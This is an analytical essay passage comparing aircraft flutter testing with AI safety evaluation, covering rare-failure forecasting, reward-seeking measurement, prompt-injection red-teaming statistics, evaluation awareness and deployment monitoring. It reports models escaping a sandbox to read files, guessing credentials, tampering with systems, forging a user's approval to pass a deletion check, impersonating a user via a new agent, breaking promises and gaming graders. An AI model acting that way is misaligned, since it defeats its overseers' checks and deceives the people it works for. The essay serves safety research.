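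AI developers can accumulate operating hours much faster than aircraft makers. A million copies of a model running at once would reach three billion hours in about four months. But the model would already be in very wide use by then, so people would have taken the risk before it was measured. The hours would also be weaker evidence than their number suggests, because identical copies that receive similar requests would all fail to reveal the same faults.

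The bigger problem is that a count of failures doesn't show whether failure is getting closer. The damped two-mode wing could fly at q = 2.4 for a billion hours without fluttering and still break up if the pilot flew about 2 percent faster, at q = 2.51. Those hours are good evidence that the wing is safe at the first condition, but they provide almost no evidence about the second. To get a warning, a developer has to find something that changes before the first failure.

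### The probability behind the count

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) identifies one such quantity, a query's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model answers the query harmfully. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate p by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly.

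As people send more queries, the worst one gets worse. Jones and colleagues give each query the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Statistical theory on extreme values suggests that the score of the worst query in n should rise in a straight line with ln n. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of queries. In other words, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same factor. Here is an invented case in which the factor is 2:

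| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

Testing each of 1,000 queries once would probably reveal no failures. The forecast would still show that 100,000 queries are likely to include one that causes a failure about one time in seven.

The number of queries corresponds to airspeed, and −ln p corresponds to damping because −ln p falls towards zero as the harmful answer becomes certain. This comparison is an inference that Jones and colleagues do not make, and the pairings for the other AI research below are also inferences.

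The method was tested on Claude 3 and 3.5 models with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, as are predicted flutter speeds that are too high. Across all the test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

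They also forecast whether any of thousands of sets of instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

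The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as earlier ones, so it covers growth in the amount of use but not in its difficulty. Attackers adapt to a model, and customers find new uses for it. The experiments forecast across at most about a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas companies handle billions of queries a day. The forecast also depends on small probabilities rising smoothly. A system that behaved perfectly until its chance of success passed 90 percent would give the method nothing to extrapolate from.

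### Sudden changes during training

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can also change a model's behaviour abruptly. In one set of experiments, models of several families and sizes learned the internal directions behind misaligned behaviour within a narrow window of training steps.

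The number of training steps is the natural stand-in for airspeed, and the gradient norm is one candidate for damping. It measures how strongly the training examples push on the parameters at a given step. Arnold and Lörch found in 2025 that the gradient norm peaks well before the behaviour changes, so a developer who tracked it could have had some warning.

A developer using that warning can recognise a peak only after it has passed, and then needs to know how long the behaviour will take to change. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* proposes a law for the delay but does not establish the rigorous limits that a developer would need for fine-tuning. A peak also doesn't indicate which behaviour is about to change, or whether the change will be harmful.

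Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived a warning sign that is closer to damping. It detects critical slowing down, in which a system near certain kinds of transition takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. As a wing nears flutter, its vibrations likewise take longer to fade. But critical slowing down precedes transitions that begin continuously. A model could also jump from one behaviour to another without this slowing, much as the damped two-mode wing shows almost no sign of approaching flutter in its damping.

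### A trend across one training run

In a July 2026 experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking more directly by giving models conflicting beliefs about their grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, and the grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers in reinforcement learning. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike.

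To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one thing and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on the reverse. Any difference in the two copies' behavior then shows whose wishes the model follows. The documents described both parties' preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that everyone else shared it.

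The method was first tested on models deliberately trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. It was then applied to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can finish the job only by using it.

| | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
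| Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | 40% | 87% |
| Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The amount of reinforcement learning corresponds to airspeed and the gap corresponds to damping, except that a larger gap is worse. The bottom two rows show why an ordinary test could have missed the change. When the model believed its grader wanted honesty, it broke its promise less often at the late stage than at the early one, so a developer who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training was making it more honest.

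The gap also widened on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, leadership or even an invented European law. Results changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

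This is the closest AI measurement so far to a flight flutter trial. The researchers apply a known disturbance, measure the response and repeat the test later in the run. The method requires a lot of training, since the coding tests alone needed 36 separately trained copies for each stage. It also lacks an equivalent of zero damping, the value at which a flutter engineer knows the wing fails. Nobody knows how wide the gap can become before a model is too dangerous to use. Four stages of one run are also too few to establish whether the gap grows steadily or in jumps.

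### When the trend itself breaks

Companies have the longest records for pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text, measured before reinforcement learning begins. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

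Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. An analyst at the end of 2025, with three years of steady data, could have extended the first line with some confidence, but the forecast would have been badly wrong within months.

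Part of the break may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the graph's shape was an artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

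A LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) also offers an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If gw is right, someone who knew about the delayed research could have expected a sudden drop, even though the earlier losses did not point to one. The flutterometer's predictions for the Test Wing were similarly cautious before the trend appeared because they used knowledge that the flight data did not contain.

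On METR's graph, time stands in for airspeed and loss for damping. But a falling loss mostly shows that a model is becoming more capable, and no particular value of it marks a failure. Loss works better as a stand-in for airspeed, because it indicates how far a developer has moved into untested conditions. Pachocki's proposal, as summarised in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), uses it in roughly this way. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. The proposal still needs a stand-in for damping, which would have to come from that monitoring.

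Even if loss plays the role of airspeed, it is an incomplete measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and reward-seeking grew during that stage of the o3 run.

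## Whether tests bring out the behaviour that matters

A flight crew can measure the damping of a mode only after making that mode vibrate. If the excitation is too weak or applied in the wrong place, the instruments show little vibration and the crew moves on to the next speed. Tests of learned systems can likewise miss a problem if they don't trigger it. They can also mislead because a capable model, unlike an airframe, may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

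### Flutter that a kick did not start

According to Kehoe, a crew in 1950s flutter trials shook an aircraft's vertical stabiliser with quick rudder movements, and no flutter occurred. When the crew used small rockets, called thrusters, flutter began at a speed 5 knots lower than one already tested with the rudder, so the aircraft had flown past its flutter speed without fluttering.

Kehoe cites the case to show that control movements often excite a structure too weakly to reveal the onset of flutter. Pilots can rarely move the controls sharply enough to excite modes above about 10 cycles a second, so the rudder may hardly have disturbed the mode that mattered. The structure may also have been stable against small disturbances and unstable against large ones. Suppose the size A of a vibration changes at the rate

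A′ = −(s − 0.01·A²)·A,

where s is the rate at which a very small vibration dies out. A vibration smaller than 10√s then shrinks, and a larger one grows. Let s fall evenly from 0.04 at 400 knots to zero at 420. A kick that starts a vibration of size 1 causes flutter only above 415 knots, but a thruster that starts one of size 1.4 causes it from about 410. In this invented case the flutter speed depends on the strength of the push, and a crew that pushes gently will put it too high.

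The Transavia PL-12, a small Australian agricultural aircraft, passed its first flutter flights in 1986, in which the crew disturbed it with control movements and natural turbulence. On a later flight, the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently because rough weather shook the aircraft harder than the tests had. The NASA report *In-flight Investigation of a Rotating Cylinder-Based Structural Excitation System for Flutter Testing* (Vernon, 1993) describes what seems to be the same case, and adds that the flutter occurred inside the envelope that the trials had cleared.

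### A vane compared with natural turbulence

Vernon's own flights compared a strong source of excitation, a wingtip vane, with a weak one, natural turbulence, on the same F-16XL fighter. Engineers mounted the 10-pound vane on the left wingtip, with a slotted cylinder turning behind it. The slots sent the air alternately up and down, which pushed the wingtip at frequencies from 5 to 35 cycles a second. Before each sweep through these frequencies, the team recorded a minute of the aircraft's response to turbulence.

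In light to moderate turbulence at Mach 0.9, only the mode at 8 cycles per second responded well, and no mode above 14 cycles per second responded at all. The engineers expected the critical flutter modes to lie between 20 and 30 cycles per second. A test that relied on turbulence would have missed these modes, which the vane excited.

The vane also excited some modes weakly or not at all. A 7-second sweep missed some modes that a 30-second sweep excited, and modes above 20 cycles a second responded only weakly on the opposite wing. A fin mode at 12.5 cycles a second did not respond because too little energy reached the fin from the wingtip. Vernon could tell that this mode was missing because a ground vibration test had already listed the aircraft's modes.

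The two sources also gave different values for damping. Engineers can estimate damping from the width of a peak in the response:

g ≈ Δf/f,

where f is the frequency of the peak and Δf its width at half its maximum power. A peak at 8 cycles a second that is 0.48 wide gives a g of 0.06. If noise makes it look half as wide, the estimate falls to 0.03. Vernon's estimates were higher with the vane at every flight condition, often by as much as a factor of two, and Vernon attributes the low values to noise in the weak response to turbulence.

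American engineers had noticed the same effect in the 1950s. On the B-58 bomber, they needed at least three to four times the disturbance that turbulence supplied. Weak excitation scattered their damping estimates and tended to make them too low. An underestimate is on the safe side, since it would lead a crew to stop too early. But scatter can hide a downward trend in damping, and engineers can't estimate the damping of a mode that never responds.

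### How hard to push a model

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what an AI model can do or tends to do. They can reword a prompt, give the model tools or more time to reason, repeat a test many times, or train the model further. As in flutter tests of an aircraft, the result can depend heavily on how hard testers try to provoke the behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives an example involving prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. The security company Gray Swan trained an AI attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against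 models that reasoned before answering, without the extra detectors that Anthropic can add.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

The stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 about 34 times as often as the weaker one, and Opus 5 fell from second safest to least safe. A customer choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on the earlier figures would have picked Opus 5, which did worse against the stronger attacker.

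Fable 5.1's result partly reflects the behaviour of an older model, Opus 4.8, because its safeguards pass many coding requests to that model. All of the stronger attacker's successes came from requests passed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

Anthropic considers the stronger attacker harsher than any a customer is likely to face, because it practised on the same 40 scenarios it attacked. Flutter engineers can judge how harsh a test should be by the roughest air in which the aircraft will fly, but AI testers have to guess how much attackers will improve.

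Repeated attempts alone also raise the success rate. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, single attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate for 15 attempts would be about 5.8 percent. The measured rate is a little lower, probably because some scenarios are harder to attack than others.

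Even the wording of a question can change a test's result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. They assembled 20 versions of the question, four from an earlier study, and searched all combinations of up to five, nearly 22,000 in total, for the one that worked best on each model. A fixed set of questions that earlier researchers had chosen for GPT-4.1 understated other models' ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

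Testers often decide they have pushed hard enough when more effort stops improving the results. For Li and colleagues, the gains levelled off at about five to seven questions. That is reasonable evidence that more questions of the same kind would add little, but a different method might still add a lot. Shade's earlier version succeeded in fewer than 3 percent of 8,000 attempts against Opus 5, which a tester could have mistaken for a thorough test.

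A test can also push a system too hard. Li and colleagues decided against fine-tuning the models because doing so might overstate the models' abilities. Further training can teach a model an ability as well as reveal one. The FAA has a similar concern about aircraft, and wants manufacturers to find out before the flight how the excitation equipment affects flutter.

Sometimes a filter blocks a test input before it reaches what is being tested. Most modern aircraft with electronic controls smooth out a pilot's sudden movements. On the F-16XL, a filter removed most of any stick movement faster than about 1.6 cycles a second, so a sharp jerk of the stick would have caused very little vibration in the structure. Similarly, training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests can hide its abilities. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks these safeguards.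 In a test of its ability to run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk, though Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people.

A developer has a commercial reason to draw out a model's best performance when it measures how useful the model is, and less reason when it measures how dangerous the model is. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of the published scores of its GPT-6 Astra model, and that some experts suspected it of re-running tests under better conditions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained that OpenAI's technical report did not give the number of questions in one internal test. Without such details, an outsider cannot judge whether a low score on a dangerous ability means that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed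 to bring it out.

### What AI testers have instead of a list of modes

Engineers use an equation to list the modes that a flutter test should excite, then check the list with a ground test. The list can still be incomplete, as the E-6A showed, but an engineer can compare each flight with it to see which modes did not respond.

AI testers also work from lists, but theirs contain behaviours that someone has already seen or imagined. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote about 2,100 instructions for test scenarios. Other AI models used them to run about 4,100 investigations, and Anthropic scored the results for deception, self-preservation, reckless use of tools and many other behaviours. Anthropic acknowledges that these investigations rarely cover very long tasks or several AI agents working together, and it considers some behaviours too rare for any practical number of investigations to measure.

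Outside evaluators, not this audit, caught the most serious recent incidents. In a milder case, a partner ran thousands of trials of Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and in one of them the model used a compiler outside the sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test.

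Testers sometimes discover by accident a behaviour they need to test for. During Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that a few practice tasks opened with a login screen but supplied no password, so training was rewarding the model for guessing one. Anthropic built a new test around this situation, and every production Claude model it tried looked for or guessed credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 also tampered more seriously with the system in about 20 percent of runs.

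Anthropic's earlier checks of its training tasks missed the problem, although a behaviour that appears in every run should be easy to find. This was partly because it ran the checks with weaker models, which could not find some of the tricks. It has since found that weaker models discover more of them when given much more computing time and better prompts. A strong mode in an aircraft can also stay hidden if nobody shakes the aircraft at that mode's frequency, but the flutter engineer knows the frequency in advance.

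### Telling a test from real use

Even a strong test of the right behaviour can mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Needham and co-authors were the first to measure this ability systematically, in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, the study gave nine frontier models parts of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acted as an agent.

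These scores compare pairs of transcripts. If S is how test-like a transcript seems to the model, the score is

P(S_test > S_real) + ½·P(S_test = S_real).

The score is the chance that the model ranks a random test transcript above a random transcript of real use, with ties counting half. A question that mentions tests may make every transcript seem more test-like, but if it raises all the values equally, the score does not change, because it depends only on their order.

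Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The 12 models they evaluated scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest closed model scored higher than its older closed models.

They also found a flaw in such comparisons. The model that wrote a real conversation accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed, and every model judged Claude Opus 4.5's conversations to be the most like real use. A study that mixes conversations from several models can therefore rank the judging models wrongly. Their real conversations also come from public sources, which probably differ from the traffic any company receives.

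Asking a model directly measures what it can recognise, but it may recognise far less when nobody asks, so Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

Researchers have also measured how often models mention a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite two such measurements from 2025. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on scheming tests. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than the company's earlier models.

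These rates can be high enough to spoil a test. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for leaving out the full results of one set of tests, which gave Claude Haiku 4.5 chances to commit blackmail, attempt murder and frame somebody for financial crimes. The model so often said it was being tested that Anthropic no longer trusted its behaviour to show what it would do in a real emergency.

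A model can also recognise a test without saying so, as Anthropic reports of Claude Mythos 5, so counting the times models mention a test gives only a lower limit on how often they recognise one. A related habit is reasoning about how someone will grade the work. Early in Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic found such reasoning in most of the long coding tasks, even after excluding prompts that mentioned grading. In the tasks meant to teach good conduct, the rate was about 5 percent at the end of training. Anthropic worries more about the smaller figure, because a model that thinks about its grader in those tasks may be learning to satisfy the grader rather than to behave well.

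### What recognition does to behaviour

OpenAI calls reasoning about graders and oversight "metagaming", after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose a move inside it. OpenAI does not consider metagaming harmful in itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring or training. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were very interested in how their evaluation was scored (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

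After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Astra may behave differently outside the test, because the failure was well known by then and a model might recognise a test built around it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that finding no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should weigh the result against the card's findings on evaluation awareness.

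The effect of awareness is sometimes small. Digital Applied (2026) summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks where the risk of gaming the grader was high. In about 24 percent of training episodes, the model's internals showed signs that it was taking a grader into account, and the model almost never said so. In 6 percent it was exploiting the grader. Mostly, the awareness changed how the model presented its work, such as how much it hedged, rather than the code itself.

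Anthropic has also tried to directly suppress Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model then cooperated more often with people who wanted to misuse it, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Its overall rate of bad behaviour stayed below those of two earlier, unaltered Claude models. Mythos Preview was therefore somewhat less safe than ordinary tests had indicated, but its character was not completely different.

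Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Anthropic used a second model to describe Mythos 5.1's internal activity in words. In some transcripts, Mythos 5.1 behaved well, and the description indicated that it took the scenario for a test. In others, it apparently took the scenario for a fake and went ahead with a harmful request or an unauthorised action. If the model would have refused in a real situation, a tester who saw only the second group would overestimate the danger.

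Such a model is still risky, because it may mistake a real system for a fake one. Test systems can also be more real than the testers intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* explains that the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic found the three cases among 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. It now tests separately whether a model will take dangerous actions after concluding that its surroundings are not real. Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5.

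### Tests drawn from real use

The most direct remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. OpenAI takes some of its test prompts from real user requests and runs new models on large collections of past tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to bypass the system that reviews Codex's actions, whereas Sol tried 5 percent of the time.

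A model has less reason to suspect that a request is a test when a real person wrote it. Real requests also provide some evidence about how the model will do its actual work, which an invented blackmail plot may not. In one method, testers take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have the new model write another. But these replays can still contain clues that they are tests. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages, and conversations that had begun with a Claude model still seemed more like real use than the others did. Replacing the recent messages had therefore not removed the original model's influence.

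The larger weakness is that ordinary tasks rarely bring out the behaviour that matters. A behaviour that occurs in one task in 100,000 has a 58 percent chance of never appearing in 54,000 tasks. A system waiting for a good opportunity to act against its developers would also find few such opportunities in routine coding requests.

Real requests to an AI model resemble natural turbulence in that both occur in normal service and both may fail to bring out the behaviour that matters, although neither OpenAI nor Vernon makes the comparison. Flutter engineers can switch to a vane without making the result less reliable, because a wing responds to a force in the same way whatever its source. A more extreme scenario is more likely to bring out the behaviour in an AI model, but it is also easier for the model to recognise as a test. A tester who uses both real requests and extreme scenarios therefore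 needs some way of knowing which results the model's awareness of being tested has affected.

### Measuring awareness from inside

Internal measurements could supply that information. In 2025, according to Li and colleagues, other researchers used a simple probe to detect evaluation awareness in the activations of an open 70-billion-parameter model. Several groups have since used the steering methods described earlier to change models' behaviour in safety tests, by strengthening or weakening the internal directions associated with awareness.

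In Anthropic's work on Mythos 5.1, the model gave emotional support to a user in a long simulated conversation. Neither side mentioned a grader, but the description of the model's internal activity referred to the conversation as a graded test. Counting the model's own remarks about being tested would have missed this case.

In about 29 percent of audit scenarios, internal measurements of Mythos Preview showed signs that it was aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness* suggests that its behaviour in the other 71 percent is therefore more reliable evidence. That is probably true for those scenarios, but they may have produced no such signs because they were less extreme. If so, the results are less reliable for the more extreme situations that prompted the test.

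Anthropic applied its method for Mythos 5.1 mostly to an early version of the model and to transcripts that had already raised concern, so the findings cannot show how common each pattern is. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested may also change other things in the model, just as heavy excitation equipment can change how an aircraft vibrates. Independent evaluators usually cannot see inside a company's closed models, so they have to ask the model whether it recognises a test or rely on the company's own measurements.

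### Watching models at work

A developer can also monitor a model after testing, while it does real work. Anthropic has published detailed results from monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. The model worked around a restriction to finish a task in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation giving approval that the user had never written. In another, an assistant agent refused to post a review without direct orders from a person, so Fable 5.1 started a new agent and claimed to be the user.

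These discoveries are useful and would have been hard to anticipate. In most of these cases the model was doing real work, which mostly avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. In several cases a separate safeguard blocked the action. Monitoring showed no sign that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities or deceiving people as part of a long-term plan.

That last result depends on how well the monitor detects problems. Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, was among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at carrying out a side task undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI likewise warns that metagaming may not stay readable in a model's reasoning as training continues. A monitor that relies on that reasoning could then report fewer problems even if there were just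 as many.

Rare behaviours also matter at scale, since one that appears in one output out of 10,000 would appear 100,000 times in a billion outputs. The developer can collect examples and correct the model if each case is minor and a person can reverse it, but when a single case could do serious and lasting harm, the monitor has to stop it before it takes effect. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing records afterwards, which can improve the next model but cannot undo what the current one has done.

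## What a clearance covers, how long it lasts and who grants it

Flutter tests and AI evaluations both examine a system in a known condition, which may not last. In service, parts of an aircraft wear and break, mechanics repaint it and owners fit new equipment. AI developers keep changing their models after release, and the filters around a model can fail. A regulator has to decide which of these changes a clearance still covers, and someone needs the power to withdraw the clearance.

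### The Electra

The Lockheed Electra was a four-engine turboprop airliner of the late 1950s. On 29 September 1959 a Braniff Airways Electra lost its left wing over Texas, killing all 34 people on board. The aircraft had flown only 132 hours, according to Plane & Pilot's *Fixing Flutter Is Nothing New*. On 17 March 1960 a Northwest Airlines Electra lost its right wing over Indiana, killing 63.

A spinning propeller acts as a gyroscope, so a push that tilts it upwards also swings it sideways and makes its hub wobble in a circle. On an intact Electra, the engine mounts limited this wobble and it died out quickly. The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra*, an account of both accidents, explains that a broken mount let the engine move more freely. The wobble's frequency then came close to a natural frequency of the wing, about three cycles a second, and the wobble drove the wing until it broke. Engineers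 reproduced this flutter, called whirl flutter, in a NASA wind tunnel by softening the outer engine mounts of a one-eighth-scale model.

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) reached similar conclusions. The CAB's *Aircraft Accident Report Braniff Airways, Inc. Lockheed Electra N9705C* notes that the wobble could persist and couple with the wing once an engine's mounting was less stiff than normal. The CAB's *Aircraft Accident Report Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra N121US* lists reduced stiffness and severe clear-air turbulence as contributing factors.

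The mounts probably broke in hard landings. Pilots used to older airliners cut the power well above the runway. On the Electra, this greatly increased propeller drag and stopped the propellers from blowing air over the wing, so the aircraft dropped. Passengers on the Northwest aircraft's previous flight described a very hard landing at Chicago. An engine with a broken upper mount did not droop, so a crew walking around the aircraft could not see the damage.

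Three days after the second crash, the FAA cut the Electra's maximum cruising speed from 324 to 275 knots. But 275 knots was the last speed in the Braniff flight engineer's log, nine minutes before the wing failed. Five days after setting that limit, the FAA lowered it to 225 knots. It lifted the restriction nearly a year later, once Lockheed had strengthened the mounts and wings. Time reported that test pilots first flew 100 hours of take-offs, landings and dives, including a test with a deliberately weakened engine mount.

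The two-mode wing shows why a speed margin gives little protection against a broken part. The upper mode, with ω₂² = 9, represents an engine on its mount. Flutter starts at q = 2.5, and the 20 percent speed margin of the Electra's day allows a dive speed at q = 1.74. Losing 17 percent of the mount's stiffness removes the whole margin, and losing 40 percent makes flutter start at q = 0.7, or about 64 percent of the dive speed. These figures are only an illustration because the equations leave out the gyroscopic forces involved in real whirl flutter.

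### The rule on single failures

The Federal Aviation Agency's *Revision of the Flutter, Deformation, and Vibration Requirements* (1963) explains that the usual calculations included the mass of the engine and propeller and the natural frequency of their suspension, but left out the forces on a wobbling propeller. Flutter experts had agreed that those forces had no important effect on the wing. They may have been right about earlier airliners, which had smaller propellers and less powerful engines. (The agency is now the Federal Aviation Administration.)

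The new rule took effect in October 1964. It added the propeller forces to the calculation and required an aircraft to stay free of flutter up to its dive speed after any reasonably probable single failure. The manufacturer had to consider a break in any one part holding an engine, a propeller spinning too fast, and the failure of any one element of the main flight controls. It also had to consider a broken mount together with a feathered propeller, whose blades the crew has turned edge-on to the air. A manufacturer could leave out some structural failures by showing that the part was strong enough, and resistant enough to fatigue, to make failure very unlikely.

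The Federal Aviation Agency answered its critics in *Flutter, Deformation, and Vibration Requirements*. One had argued that manufacturers would meet the basic requirements voluntarily. The agency replied that the change was meant to establish and record minimum standards. Another complained that officials in different regions would disagree about what "reasonably probable" meant. The agency kept the phrase, which left its officials to interpret it.

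AI developers also test models with safeguards missing, as Anthropic does with its "helpful-only" models and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A helpful-only test measures how much harm a model could do if its refusals failed. These tests resemble the Electra flight with the weakened mount, except that Lockheed had to show that the aircraft was still safe after the failure. A model that could do a lot of harm without its refusals may still be released, provided the developer trusts the other safeguards.

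That trust depends on the safeguards failing independently. Two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 100 will both miss only one in 10,000 if their mistakes are unrelated. But if the same trick defeats both, they will miss one in 100, and the second filter adds nothing. An AI version of the 1964 rule would require the developer to switch off each safeguard in turn and show that the rest still kept the risk acceptable.

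Deciding which failures to leave out of a clearance would be harder for a learned system. Engineers can use a steel mount's strength and the loads on it to estimate how often it will break. But an attacker who finds a way past a filter can repeat it at will and publish it, so a failure that was rare in tests may become common within a day.

### Paint, weights and worn hinges

The FAA does not ask for new flutter tests after every change to an aircraft. A manufacturer can skip a new ground vibration test if it shows that its changes to structure or mass do not affect flutter. It can skip new flight trials only if the changes are minor and it shows through analysis or ground tests that their effect is negligible.

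Even a small change in weight can matter for flutter. If most of a control surface's weight lies behind its hinge, the surface tends to lag when the wing moves, which can let the airflow add energy to the vibration. Designers often prevent this with a balance weight ahead of the hinge. Two pounds of new paint would be negligible in a large airliner's total weight, but if the paint lay on average ten inches behind the hinge, balancing it would take another four pounds placed five inches ahead of the hinge.

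The FAA wants manufacturers to state how far out of balance a control surface may be after repair or painting. Water, ice and dirt should not collect near the surface's trailing edge, and the balance weight must not be loose on its arm. Unless the manufacturer has calculated the actual loads, the weight and its supports should withstand 100 times the force of gravity at right angles to the surface and 30 times in the other directions.

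The clearance depends on maintaining the parts that wear. Manufacturers limit how loose hinges, actuators and engine mounts can become. They test flutter dampers, which absorb vibration, to decide how often mechanics should inspect and replace them. To catch hidden failures like the Electra's broken mounts, manufacturers may add automatic checks before flight or require more frequent inspections.

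Plane & Pilot gives an example of what can happen when maintenance is poor. In March 2005 a de Havilland DHC-2 carrying three passengers began shaking violently near Mount McKinley in Alaska. The pilot suspected the engine and shut it down, but the shaking stopped only when the aircraft slowed to 80 miles an hour. Both wings were damaged. Investigators found the right aileron and the rudder badly out of balance, and blamed improper maintenance of the ailerons. The manufacturer had warned about flutter in this type 25 years earlier.

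### Changes to a released model

An update may fine-tune a model, give it new tools, or do both. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. New tools leave the parameters unchanged but let the model do more with the same answers, since a model that could only describe a command can now run it.

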